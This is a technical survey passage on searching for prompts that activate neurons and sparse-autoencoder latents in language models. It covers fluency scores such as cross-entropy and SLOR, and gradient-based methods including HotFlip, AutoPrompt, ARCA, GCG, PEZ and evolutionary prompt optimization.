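Graham and colleagues compared cross-entropy with human judgements of fluency. Five people each rated the same 80 texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 20 texts from each of four sources (EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o). The average ratings were highly reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95. The averages had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in the same order.

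This is good evidence that cross-entropy can distinguish GPT-4o's sentences from word salad. It is weaker evidence that cross-entropy can rank two prompts from the same search, because pooling sources of very different quality raises the correlation. Kann and colleagues compared negative cross-entropy with human ratings of 2,955 sentences that four computer systems had shortened. The correlation was 0.403 across all four systems, but ranged from 0.128 to 0.342 within single systems. Their scorer was a small network trained on news that predates large language models, so the absolute values are out of date, but the correlation could be lower within single systems for any scorer.

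The 80 texts also came from the story task, in which the target is an output word and repetition helps little. Prompts for SAE latents may fail in other ways. The source of the EPO-Inpainting texts is also unclear, because the paper's main results for the story task omit that method.

Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and fluency in a study of conditioning, which means pushing a model to write about a given concept or to avoid toxic language. They applied several techniques to four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and generated continuations of up to 100 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model then rated each continuation's fluency as 0, 1 or 2. Across 48 combinations of model and technique, average fluency had a rank correlation of 0 with average perplexity and 0.81 with the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words). The ratings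 seem reliable, since the researchers' own scores matched the rating model's exactly on 1,004 of 1,188 texts, with a kappa of 0.62 (a measure of agreement beyond chance).

The two results are compatible because the bad texts failed in different ways. In the story task they were mostly garbled, which raises perplexity. In the conditioning study many were repetitive loops, which lower perplexity and so score as fluent, while some of the best texts had high perplexities because of their rich vocabulary. A search for activating prompts can produce both garbled and looping text, so the correlation of 0.94 doesn't carry over to targets that reward repetition.

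The type-token ratio is useful for catching loops, but despite its correlation of 0.81, it can't replace perplexity for catching nonsense. In a 12-token prompt, word salad usually gets a perfect score. For example, "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA" doesn't repeat a single word.

### Other ways to score fluency

One family of scores corrects for word frequency. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which Kann and colleagues recommend, compares a sentence's probability with the probability its words would have if each occurred independently at its usual rate:

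$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here p<sub>M</sub>(S) is the language model's probability for the sentence S, p<sub>u</sub>(S) is the product of its words' overall frequencies, and |S| is its length in words. Suppose "France" has a log frequency of −8 and a log probability of −4 at the end of the sentence about citizenship, while "Tuvalu" has −14 and −10. Switching from "France" to "Tuvalu" lowers the six-word sentence's log probability by 6 nats, so its cross-entropy rises by 1 nat per word. SLOR stays the same because each name's log probability in context is 4 nats higher than its log frequency.

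On the shortened sentences, SLOR had a correlation of 0.454 with human ratings, compared with 0.403 for negative cross-entropy and 0.325 for perplexity. Cross-entropy and perplexity rank sentences identically, but their correlations differ because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, which lets a few very high values dominate an ordinary correlation. This is a reason to report averages and correlations in cross-entropy. None of these correlations is close to 1, but the raters didn't agree closely with one another either.

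To compute SLOR, *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) counts word frequencies with the same tokenizer as the language model and scores only the part of the sentence that follows a fixed opening. Skipping the opening suits prompts that begin with a chat marker. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that for some later models, PenLP, which adjusts for length but not for word frequency, matches human judgements better than SLOR.

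SLOR would also be a risky penalty to use inside a search. Once "Tuvalu" has appeared a few times in a row, the next repeat is almost certain, so its log probability is close to 0 and it contributes nearly 14 to the sum, compared with 4 in the fluent sentence. Maximising SLOR would therefore strongly favour repeating the rarest word available. The score is safer for ranking finished prompts that have been checked for loops.

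A change to the ordinary penalty removes some of the incentive to repeat. Cardoso and colleagues let the user set a threshold τ and penalise only the excess above it:

$$\text{penalty}(t) = \lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \text{cross-entropy}(t) - \tau)$$

When τ is set to the average cross-entropy of ordinary text, a loop with a cross-entropy of 1 is penalized no less than normal prose with a cross-entropy of 3.5. The loop can still score higher by activating the feature more strongly, but no longer by being more predictable.

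A large language model can also judge fluency. In the conditioning study, the judge was told to ignore whether a text was complete, relevant or informative, which suits prompts that stop mid-word. Macocco and colleagues got better agreement with human ratings when the judge gave its score before its explanation. They could then leave out the explanation, which cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10. They consider such ratings reliable only from very large models, so using a judge to score every candidate in a search would take too much compute. A grammar classifier needs less. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* uses one trained on sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, but such a classifier may mark down any prompt that isn't a whole sentence.

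Another option is to score the results with a held-out language model, one that takes no part in the search. It should come from a different model family, so that it is less likely to share the quirks of the model that guides the search. If a prompt has low perplexity under the guiding model but high perplexity under the held-out one, the search has probably exploited a quirk of the guiding model. A held-out model can't detect repetitive loops, though, because every competent language model assigns them high probability.

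### Choosing and reporting a scorer

The evidence supports using a cheap scorer during the search and stricter checks afterwards.

1. Search with self-perplexity, or with a larger model that shares the tokenizer if there is enough compute. Fix the start marker, and for a chat model the turn marker, then score every token after them.
2. Before searching, score a few thousand slices of ordinary text that have the same length and opening markers as the prompts. Set the upper limit at a percentile of these scores, such as the 98th, which for 12-token slices of the Pile would be close to the limit of 6.
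3. Filter out loops with a direct measure of repetition instead of a lower limit on cross-entropy. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports the share of repeated four-word sequences and the unigram entropy next to perplexity. Its cut-off for low variety, an entropy of 5, doesn't transfer to short prompts, because 12 tokens can't exceed 3.6 bits even if they are all different.
4. Score the finished prompts with a held-out model, in nats per character, and read the ones on which the two scorers disagree most.
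5. Ask people, or a large judge model, to rate a sample that mixes prompts with dataset examples, without showing them the activations. Calculate the correlation with cross-entropy separately for each search method.

A report should name the scoring model and give the prompt length, the fixed opening and the treatment of the first token. It should also state how it averages, because "mean perplexity" can refer to either the average of the prompts' perplexities or the exponential of their average cross-entropy. Two prompts with cross-entropies of 3 and 9 have perplexities of 20 and 8,103, so the first method gives 4,062 and the second gives 403.

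In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) searched for eight-token prompts that reduce traits such as sycophancy. Their most effective prompts were often fragmentary or mixed several languages, so they describe self-perplexity as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training distribution, not of its readability. They report results for the whole range of trade-offs between fluency and effect instead of applying a cut-off, so readers can set their own.

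## Using gradients to choose which token to change

A search can't run the model on every possible edit to a prompt, so most methods use gradients to guess which edits are worth testing.

### The substitution estimate

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this gradient-based estimate to find misspellings that mislead a text classifier. In a news article about Soweto, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The same calculation works for replacing tokens instead of characters.

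Suppose position i of the prompt t holds token a, whose embedding is e<sub>a</sub>. One backward pass through the model gives g<sub>i</sub>, the derivatives of the objective L with respect to each number in that embedding. If the embedding changed by a tiny amount δ, L would change by δ · g<sub>i</sub>, the sum of each entry of δ multiplied by its derivative. Replacing a with another token b changes the embedding by e<sub>b</sub> − e<sub>a</sub>. That is not a tiny amount, but the estimate treats it as one:

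$$L(t_{i \to b}) - L(t) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

Here t<sub>i→b</sub> is the prompt with b at position i. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function with a linear one that has the same slope at the current point.

One forward and backward pass gives g<sub>i</sub> for every position. The program multiplies these gradients by the embedding table to score every vocabulary token at every position. For 12 tokens in Pythia-12B, this scoring step takes about 3 billion multiplications, roughly 2% of the computation in one forward pass.

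Many papers describe the calculation with one-hot vectors instead. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table, so the derivative with respect to b's entry in that vector is e<sub>b</sub> · g<sub>i</sub>. This leaves out e<sub>a</sub> · g<sub>i</sub>, which is the same for every candidate at position i and so matters only for comparisons between positions. Both versions therefore rank the tokens at a given position identically, although *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists them as a difference between methods.

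A toy case shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, x and y, and that the objective is

$$f(x, y) = 0.6x + 0.8y - (x - 1)^2$$

The current token's embedding is at (1, 0), where f is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Replacing it with the token at (2, 1) changes the embedding by (1, 1), so the estimated gain is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The true value of f there is 1.0, so the actual gain is only 0.4.

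| Candidate | Estimated gain | True gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.4 | −3.6 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1 |

The estimate correctly ranks (2, 1) first, and it is the only substitution that raises f. But the estimate ranks (−1, 2) second, although that substitution lowers f by far the most. All three estimates are positive, even though two of the substitutions lower f. The remedy is to run the model on several of the top-ranked candidates and keep the one with the highest actual score.

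Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked changes by the estimate alone. To combine several changes, they ran a beam search that recomputed the gradient after each change and added up the estimated gains. This worked well on characters. With a beam of 10 and at most 10% of the characters changed, the classifier gave a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. A language model's vocabulary is hundreds of times larger than an alphabet, so many more bad candidates can get a high estimate.

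### Longer jumps, larger errors

In the toy case, the error is exactly the square of the change in x, because (x − 1)² is the only curved part of f. The tokens at (2, 1) and (0, 1) change x by 1, and the token at (−1, 2) changes it by 2, so its error is four times as large. In general, if the gradient changes by at most C per unit of distance, the error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, C\, \lVert e_b - e_a \rVert^2$$

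where the double bars denote the length of the jump. The estimate is therefore most reliable for tokens close to the current one.

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) uses the same estimate to draw random samples from probability distributions over discrete variables. It proves that, compared with a sampler that scores every possible move exactly, this sampler keeps at least a fraction e<sup>−CD²/2</sup> of the efficiency per step, where C measures how curved the function is and D is the longest jump allowed. For one grid of on/off units, C is at most 0.8 and D is 1, so the sampler keeps at least 67% of the efficiency, a small loss for a method that needs far fewer evaluations. But the guarantee weakens quickly as C grows, falling below 0.01% when C is 20 and D is still 1, and nothing suggests that a deep language model is as smooth as that grid.

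Wu and colleagues blame the estimate's errors on long jumps in embedding space, so their program avoids them. It looks for glitch tokens, which a model fails to repeat when asked. At each step, it considers only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, runs the model on the eight with the highest estimates, and moves to the best. On average, 612 of its first 1,000 guesses were real glitch tokens, 10.5% more than earlier detectors found. Those detectors looked for patterns in the embeddings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of short jumps.

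Short jumps can also make strongly activating text harder to find. Some strong activators, such as "for" in the BERT experiment by Bäuerle and Wexler, have only weak neighbours, so a search limited to near neighbours could reach them only by first moving to a weak one. Such a search would probably work better for improving a good prompt than for finding one.

### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added the re-scoring step. They wanted a short string of tokens that would work with any film review. The model reads the review, then the string, then a blank, and the word it predicts for the blank should show whether the review is positive. The best string for the model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. Each update changes one token of the string:

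1. Add the current string to a batch of reviews, and average the gradient at one position over the batch.
2. Score the whole vocabulary with the averaged gradient, and list the k tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Run the model with each of these k tokens in place, on a separate batch of reviews, and keep the token that works best.

The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average objective, so the candidate tokens work for reviews in general. Using a separate batch in the last step filters out tokens that only happened to work for the first batch.

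A search for a single prompt that activates a feature has no batch, so it can skip the averaging. Averaging helps when the prompt has to work next to varying text. For example, Saini and colleagues append each candidate prompt to a changing batch of questions because they want prompts that reduce sycophancy on any question.

Shin and colleagues set k to 10 or 100. Each of the k tokens needs its own forward pass, so one round over all 12 positions of a prompt takes 1,200 forward passes when k is 100. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) criticises AutoPrompt for needing so much computation.

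### ARCA

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent (ARCA). Coordinate ascent visits the positions in turn and chooses the best token for each while the others stay fixed. ARCA keeps AutoPrompt's re-scoring but improves the estimate used to rank the vocabulary at each position.

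AutoPrompt takes the gradient with the current token in place. ARCA puts several random tokens v<sub>1</sub>, …, v<sub>m</sub> in that position, computes the gradient for each in one batch, and scores every token v with the average:

$$\text{score}(v) = e_v \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} g_i(v_j)$$

The toy case shows why averaging can help. If the program places each of the four tokens in turn and averages the gradients, the result is (1.6, 0.8). The scores are 4.0 for (2, 1), 1.6 for the current token, 0.8 for (0, 1) and 0 for (−1, 2). This is the true order, whereas the ordinary estimate ranks the current token last. The averaged gradient still overestimates the gain from (2, 1) as 2.4 instead of 0.4, but the order matters more than the size of the estimate when a method re-scores its candidates. A real program can average over only a small sample of the vocabulary, so its ranking will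 not always be this accurate.

Jones and colleagues tested the idea by looking for prompts that GPT-2 completes with a given phrase. They counted only phrases for which at least one method succeeded at least once. For three-token phrases, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs, AutoPrompt in 29% and a method based on Gumbel-Softmax in 4%. The phrases were fixed in advance, so averaging was the only relevant difference between ARCA and AutoPrompt. ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt was smaller when the phrases were names of US senators (72% to 58%), and smaller still for those names on the larger model GPT-J (58% to 50%).

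ARCA's other change matters for any objective that includes fluency. A token affects the fluency penalty through how surprising it is given the earlier tokens and how surprising it makes the later ones. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding captures only the effect on later tokens, because the embedding enters the model only after the model has predicted that position. At the last position there are no later tokens, so the fluency part of the gradient is zero for every candidate.

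This information is easy to recover, because a forward pass already gives the exact probability of every vocabulary entry at every position. ARCA uses these probabilities directly and estimates only the rest. Applied to the objective for activating prompts, the split is

$$L_\lambda(t_{i \to v}) = \underbrace{f(t_{i \to v}) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{j > i} \ln p(t_j \mid \ldots, v, \ldots)}_{\text{estimated with the gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{n} \ln p(v \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})}_{\text{exact}} + \text{constant}$$

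The constant covers the tokens before position i, which the substitution doesn't affect. Suppose λ is 3, the prompt has 12 tokens, and two candidates for the last position have surprises of 2 and 14 nats. The exact term separates them by 3 units of the objective. A ranking based only on the embedding gradient would treat them as equally fluent, and the difference would appear only if both reached the re-scoring step.

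In a harder task, Jones and colleagues searched jointly for a prompt and its completion, with conditions on the wording of both. ARCA reliably found pairs that met the conditions, and AutoPrompt never did. Jones and colleagues attribute this difference to the term that ARCA computes exactly.

Thompson and colleagues use the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the one-hot vectors, rather than treating fluency separately. They say that separate treatment would probably make the penalty more reliable but would add another setting to tune. Whether their gradient includes a token's own surprise depends on the code, because the cross-entropy formula uses each token both as a model input and as a prediction target. If the program differentiates through both uses, the one-hot gradient contains ln p(v | t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>i−1</sub>) exactly. If it differentiates only through the input,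 each token's own surprise drops out. This can be checked by setting f to zero and looking at the gradient for the last position, which should vary with each token's log probability. If it is zero everywhere, the search is choosing candidates without accounting for their own surprise.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the method that most work on feature visualization builds on. Thompson and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues describe essentially the same loop:

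1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt. Use the token gradient to list the k most promising tokens at every position.
2. Make r copies of the prompt. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
3. Run the model on all r copies, and make the best one the new prompt.

AutoPrompt tests every listed token at one position, while GCG tests a random sample of the listed tokens across all positions. GCG can therefore use a longer list without testing more edits per step. Thompson and colleagues set k to 512 and r to 32. The gradient narrows about 600,000 possible edits to 6,144, and the program tests 32 of them, or about one in 190. Testing all 6,144 would make a step more thorough, but the same compute could run more than 150 ordinary steps, each with a fresh gradient.

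As Thompson and colleagues describe the loop, the new prompt always comes from the r copies, even if all of them score worse than the prompt they came from. The score can therefore fall between steps. This helps the search leave a prompt that no tested edit improves, but it means the program should record the best prompt so far. Their own method, EPO, reduces to this loop when it uses a population of one prompt and no fluency penalty.

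The lists of promising tokens also help interpret a finished prompt. At each position, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements chosen with the gradient and recorded the activation for the best and the worst. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the feature depends on that exact token. If the worst replacement causes a large drop but the best causes almost none, the position matters but several tokens would work there.

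### PEZ

PEZ, a method from Wen and colleagues, doesn't test candidates. It keeps a second copy of the prompt made of free embeddings, which don't have to match real tokens. At each step it finds the real token nearest to each free embedding, computes the gradient at those real tokens, and uses it to update the free copy. Optimizing the embeddings directly and rounding only at the end would use gradients from points that match no token.

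Rounding the prompt after every step would not work either, because a small step usually rounds back to the same token. In the toy case with a step size of 0.1, each update would move (1, 0) to (1.06, 0.08), which rounds back to (1, 0). PEZ lets the small updates accumulate in the free copy and reaches (2, 1) on the eighth update. A few updates later it drifts back to (1, 0), because it never compares the scores of the two. This is why *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and returns the best prompt from the whole run. PEZ needs only one forward and one backward pass per step, but it relies entirely on the gradient and has no re-scoring step to correct a misleading one.

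### How good the estimate is on SAE latents

Cardoso and colleagues measured the estimate's reliability on 50 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they replayed the best and the worst of six GCG runs. At every step, they generated 64 new substitutions from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens and 64 from the model's next-token predictions, and recorded which ones raised the activation. The replay then continued along its original path, so both sources of candidates were tested on the same prompts.

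Among the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, a token near the bottom of the list was about as likely to raise the activation as one near the top. However, large improvements were more common near the top, and the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate has a poor signal-to-noise ratio. That is fair for fine distinctions among the top 1,024 tokens, but those are only about 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary. Improving tokens could be spread evenly among them and still be much more common there than in the rest of the vocabulary. When the researchers sampled tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the improving ones did tend to rank better. The estimate is therefore better at ruling out most of the vocabulary than at ordering the tokens that remain.

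Filtering by gradient also discards some good tokens. Among the substitutions drawn from the model's predictions, the ones that raised the activation formed two clusters. One had very good gradient ranks, as expected. The other consisted mostly of punctuation and formatting tokens and had the worst ranks in the vocabulary, so GCG would never have tested them. This could be a serious gap, because *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that both optimized and ordinary prompts depend on punctuation and nouns for their effect.

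The size of the gap is uncertain because the test counted improvements at each rank without dividing by the number of attempts. Language models often predict punctuation. If many of the 64 predicted tokens were commas and line breaks, these would account for many of the improvements, even if each one rarely helped. The result shows that some tokens at the bottom of the ranking are useful, but not that a token there is more likely to help than one in the middle.

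In the main benchmark, beam search, which uses no gradients, beat GCG on 43.6% of 486 latents. Beam search tested about 41,000 candidates per latent and GCG about 9,600, but only GCG also ran backward passes. GCG did better in the early layers and beam search in the last ones. This may be because more layers of computation separate the embeddings from a late latent, which makes the objective more curved and the gradient estimate less accurate. Measuring the estimate's accuracy layer by layer would test this explanation.

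### How many candidates to list

The results matter for choosing k, which means different things in the two methods. In AutoPrompt, k is the number of forward passes per update, so a small k mainly saves compute. In GCG, k is the length of the list from which the program draws at random, and changing it doesn't affect the amount of compute.

A longer list makes the highest-ranked tokens rarer in the sample. The table shows the chance that a GCG step with 32 candidates tests at least one token ranked in the top ten for its position.

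| k | Listed edits for a 12-token prompt | Chance of testing a top-ten token |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 768 | over 99% |
| 128 | 1,536 | 93% |
| 512 | 6,144 | 47% |
| 1,024 | 12,288 | 27% |

Cardoso and colleagues found improvements spread evenly across this range, but the large ones are concentrated at the top of the list. GCG keeps only the best of its 32 candidates, so a few large gains help it more than many small ones. This favours a shorter list than the usual 512, at least early in a search. Comparing several values of k on the same latents would be better evidence than this inference.

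Very short lists are risky because all the top-ranked tokens at a position get their high scores from the same gradient, so they tend to fail together when it is misleading. A list of ten tokens per position also allows only 120 edits to a 12-token prompt, and the program would try most of them within a dozen steps if the prompt stopped changing.

Instead of using a fixed cut-off, a search can sample from all the tokens, giving those with higher estimated gains a higher probability. Grathwohl and colleagues make the probability proportional to e<sup>gain/2</sup>. In the toy case, (2, 1) gets 46% of the draws, (−1, 2) gets 28% and (0, 1) gets 26%. Dividing by 2 suits objectives that are log probabilities. For a latent whose activation peaks at 200, the divisor would have to be much larger, or nearly every draw would go to the top-ranked token.

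No practical value of k would include the punctuation, because a list long enough to reach the bottom ranks would contain the whole vocabulary. Those tokens have to come from another source, and the model's own predictions are the obvious one. ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, draws its candidates at each step from either the gradient lists or the predictions, with equal probability. Steps that use the predictions skip the backward pass, which lets ADAPT work with more prompts at once.

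In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) sample each replacement token from the model's predictions. In 80% of draws they allow only tokens that are also on the gradient's list, and in the other 20% they ignore the gradient. Most candidates are therefore both plausible in context and promising for the feature, but tokens with a very poor gradient rank, such as a comma, are still tested occasionally.

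## Balancing activation and fluency with a population of prompts

A search needs a value of λ before it can rank two prompts, and Thompson and colleagues found no reliable way to choose one in advance. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), searches with several values at once. It returns prompts ranging from fluent ones that activate the feature weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly, and the researcher then chooses which to use.

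### Why one λ doesn't suit every feature

λ is an exchange rate: the amount of activation that makes up for one extra nat of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is an average over the prompt's n tokens, so one extra unit of activation makes up for n/λ nats of total surprise. For a 12-token prompt at a λ of 1, that is 12 nats. The search will therefore accept a prompt up to 160,000 times less probable in return for one more unit of activation. At a λ of 10, it will accept one only up to 3.3 times less probable.

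How much fluency a prompt loses for each unit of activation it gains depends on the feature. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B and listed the prompts with the best trade-offs. The table shows which prompt on each list scores highest at a λ of 1, and how high λ must be before the top-scoring prompt has a perplexity below 100.

| Neuron | Activation at λ = 1 | Perplexity at λ = 1 | λ needed for perplexity below 100 |
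|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 4.71 | 549 | 1.15 |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 1.98 | 112 | 1.77 |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.61 | 57 | 0.71 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 2.84 | 66 | 0.33 |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 4.84 | 378 | 1.51 |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 2.66 | 38 | 0.57 |

The same λ produces ordinary text for one neuron and a prompt well outside the normal range for another. Keeping perplexity below 100 requires a λ about five times as high in layer 7 as in layer 17. Each neuron had only one run, so some of this variation is due to chance, but anyone who fixed λ in advance would face the same randomness.

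Some targets do have a natural exchange rate. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, start from an answer a and look for a question q that would produce it. Their target is the log probability of the answer, which has the same units as fluency, so Bayes' rule fixes the weights:

$$\ln P(q \mid a) = \ln P(a \mid q) + \ln P(q) + \text{constant}$$

ln P(q) equals minus n times the question's cross-entropy, so λ has to equal n. Activations aren't linked to probability in this way, so no rule determines λ for them.

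Even a principled λ doesn't guarantee a readable result. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG on this objective from random tokens, it produced "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" as a question about Roger Federer. GCG's results were much more fluent when it started from a question drafted by a model trained to work backwards from answers. The objective was the same in both cases, so the searches from random tokens had missed good prompts that would have scored well on it.

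### The algorithm

EPO keeps a population of M prompts, one for each of M values of λ. Each place in the population is called a slot. The program works as follows:

1. Fill the slots with M prompts of n tokens each, either random or supplied by the researcher.
2. Run the model forward and backward on each prompt. Use the token gradient of the full objective, including the fluency penalty, to list the k most promising tokens at every position.
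3. Make r children of each prompt. Each child has one position, chosen at random, where a random token from that position's list replaces the old one.
4. Run the model on all M × r children, and record each child's activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each λ<sub>i</sub>, put the child with the highest score in slot i. Then go back to step 2.

If C is the set of all children, the last step is

$$t_i \leftarrow \underset{c \in C}{\text{argmax}} \; \big[ f(c) - \lambda_i \cdot \text{cross-entropy}(c) \big]$$

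In EPO, every child competes for all M slots, so a prompt found under one λ can fill the slot for another. Scoring a child under every λ takes almost no extra compute, because only the weight changes, not the child's activation or cross-entropy. Suppose a slot with a low λ holds a garbled prompt that contains a strongly activating word. If one of its children replaces some of the garbage with a sensible token, that child may become the best candidate for a slot with a higher λ. A child of a high-λ prompt can also take a slot with a lower λ.

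The program selects with replacement, so one child can fill several slots. Thompson and colleagues found that requiring a different child for each slot worked substantially worse. They don't explain why, but most random edits make a prompt worse, so choosing eight different children would often mean keeping bad ones. However, selecting with replacement can leave the population with many copies or near-copies of one prompt.

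With M = 1 and λ = 0, EPO reduces to GCG, and Graham and colleagues ran their GCG baseline as EPO with a population of one. With M = 1 and λ > 0, EPO is GCG with a fluency penalty, and the user again has to guess λ. As in GCG, parents don't compete with their children, so the program should save good prompts in a separate archive as it finds them.

### Selection on real prompts

The prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for neuron 0 in layer 2 show how λ changes the outcome. The last three columns give each prompt's score when λ is 0.1, 1 and 10. The table omits stray punctuation at the end of two prompts.

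| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 42 | 3.75 | −0.42 | −3.80 | −37.5 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizations. In Chap | 2.54 | 79 | 4.37 | 2.10 | −1.83 | −41.2 |
| HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap | 2.59 | 82 | 4.40 | 2.15 | −1.81 | −41.4 |
| HRC) and other discoursing agencies". In | 3.93 | 263 | 5.57 | 3.37 | −1.64 | −51.8 |
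| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 549 | 6.31 | 4.08 | −1.60 | −58.4 |
| Record Company) and other discoursing folkspackage | 5.89 | 2,057 | 7.63 | 5.13 | −1.74 | −70.4 |
| Record Company) recwith discoursing pleapackage | 6.22 | 9,698 | 9.18 | 5.30 | −2.96 | −85.6 |
| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 156,520 | 11.96 | 5.51 | −5.25 | −112.9 |

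At a λ of 0.1, the most garbled prompt ranks first, with a score of 6.71 − 0.1 × 11.96 = 5.51. Its huge perplexity lowers its score by only 1.2. At a λ of 1, the best prompt is "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In", with 4.71 − 6.31 = −1.60. At a λ of 10, it is the sentence about members holding a meeting, with −0.05 − 10 × 3.75 = −37.5. That sentence doesn't activate the neuron at all, but no other prompt on the list has enough extra activation to offset its lower fluency.

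Thompson and colleagues used eight λ values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each is about 1.93 times the one before: 0.10, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.39, 2.68, 5.18 and 10. If the prompts in the table were the only candidates, selection would give:

| Slots (λ) | Activation of the selected prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.71 |
| 0.19 | 6.22 |
| 0.37 and 0.72 | 5.89 |
| 1.39 | 2.59 |
| 2.68 | 2.54 |
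| 5.18 and 10 | −0.05 |

The prompts with activations of 3.93 and 4.71 would drop out of the population, because they score highest only when λ is between 0.89 and 1.15, and no slot has a λ in that range. Losing the prompt at 3.93 would matter because it is the most activating one with a cross-entropy below 6. Both prompts are still in the published list, presumably because the program kept an archive. The list for the layer 17 neuron has 12 prompts, more than the population can hold.

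### Restarting from one survivor

EPO often gets stuck on prompts that no single replacement improves, so every 30 iterations it restarts the population from one prompt. It draws a number λ<sub>r</sub> at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores highest at that value, and discards the rest.

The restart makes the population much worse at first, since one prompt can't be both very fluent and very activating. Thompson and colleagues report that within 10 iterations, the prompts are typically much better at every level of fluency than they were before the restart. Results still vary a lot between runs.

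The range for λ<sub>r</sub> makes fluent prompts more likely to survive a restart. If the eight prompts in the table were the population, the two most garbled ones could never survive, because they score highest only when λ is below about 0.21. In 91% of draws, the survivor would be one of the three prompts with a perplexity below 100. In 35% of draws, it would be the sentence about the meeting, which doesn't activate the neuron, so the search would have to find the trigger again. A lower maximum for λ<sub>r</sub> would be safer for a feature that is hard to activate.

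### What a run costs

A run with eight slots, 32 children per slot and 300 iterations tests 76,800 candidates. (If only the survivor has children right after a restart, the total is about 2,000 lower.) Thompson and colleagues report that a run takes about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card, which works out to about 384 candidates per second.

Testing children should take up nearly all of this time. The gradients require 8 × 300 = 2,400 forward and backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradients take about as much computation as 7,200 forward passes, less than a tenth of the total. Testing fewer children or running fewer iterations therefore saves far more time than computing gradients less often.

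Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per iteration on Gemma 2 2B with the same type of card, eight slots and 36-token prompts. They ran 150 iterations from each of three starting texts, or about eight minutes per latent. At either speed, EPO is practical for dozens or hundreds of features. An SAE with 16,384 latents would take 38 days on one card at 200 seconds per latent, but a corpus scan can cover all of them in one pass.

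### Changes for SAE latents

Shabalin and colleagues applied EPO to SAE latents and then rewrote much of the step that produces child prompts. They sample replacement tokens from the model's next-token predictions, usually filtered by the gradient's list, at a random temperature between 0 and 2. Near 0, the program nearly always picks the most likely token, while at 2 it often picks unusual ones.

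Children can also differ from their parents in more than one place. One position always changes, and every other token has a 1.5/n chance of being resampled, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. For the paper's 20-token prompts, that chance is 7.5%, so a child has about 2.4 resampled positions on average, and about 77% of children have more than one. In a tenth of cases, the program also moves a random token to another position. Replacing one token at a time could produce the same reordering only through intermediate prompts, which may score too badly to survive selection.

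The other settings also changed. The table compares the new settings with the original ones and with those Cardoso and colleagues used when they tested EPO against other methods.

| Setting | Thompson and colleagues | Shabalin and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-12B | Gemma 1 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Prompt length in tokens | 12 | 20 | 8–15 |
| Slots | 8 | 8 | 6 |
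| Children per slot | 32 | 128 | 32 |
| Iterations | 300 | 750 | 50 |
| Range of λ | 0.1–10 | 1–20 | 0.1–15 |
| Candidates per run | 76,800 | 768,000 | 9,600 |

Shabalin and colleagues tested ten times as many candidates as the original experiments did, and they didn't measure the effect of each change separately. Their good results could therefore come from better children or from a longer search.

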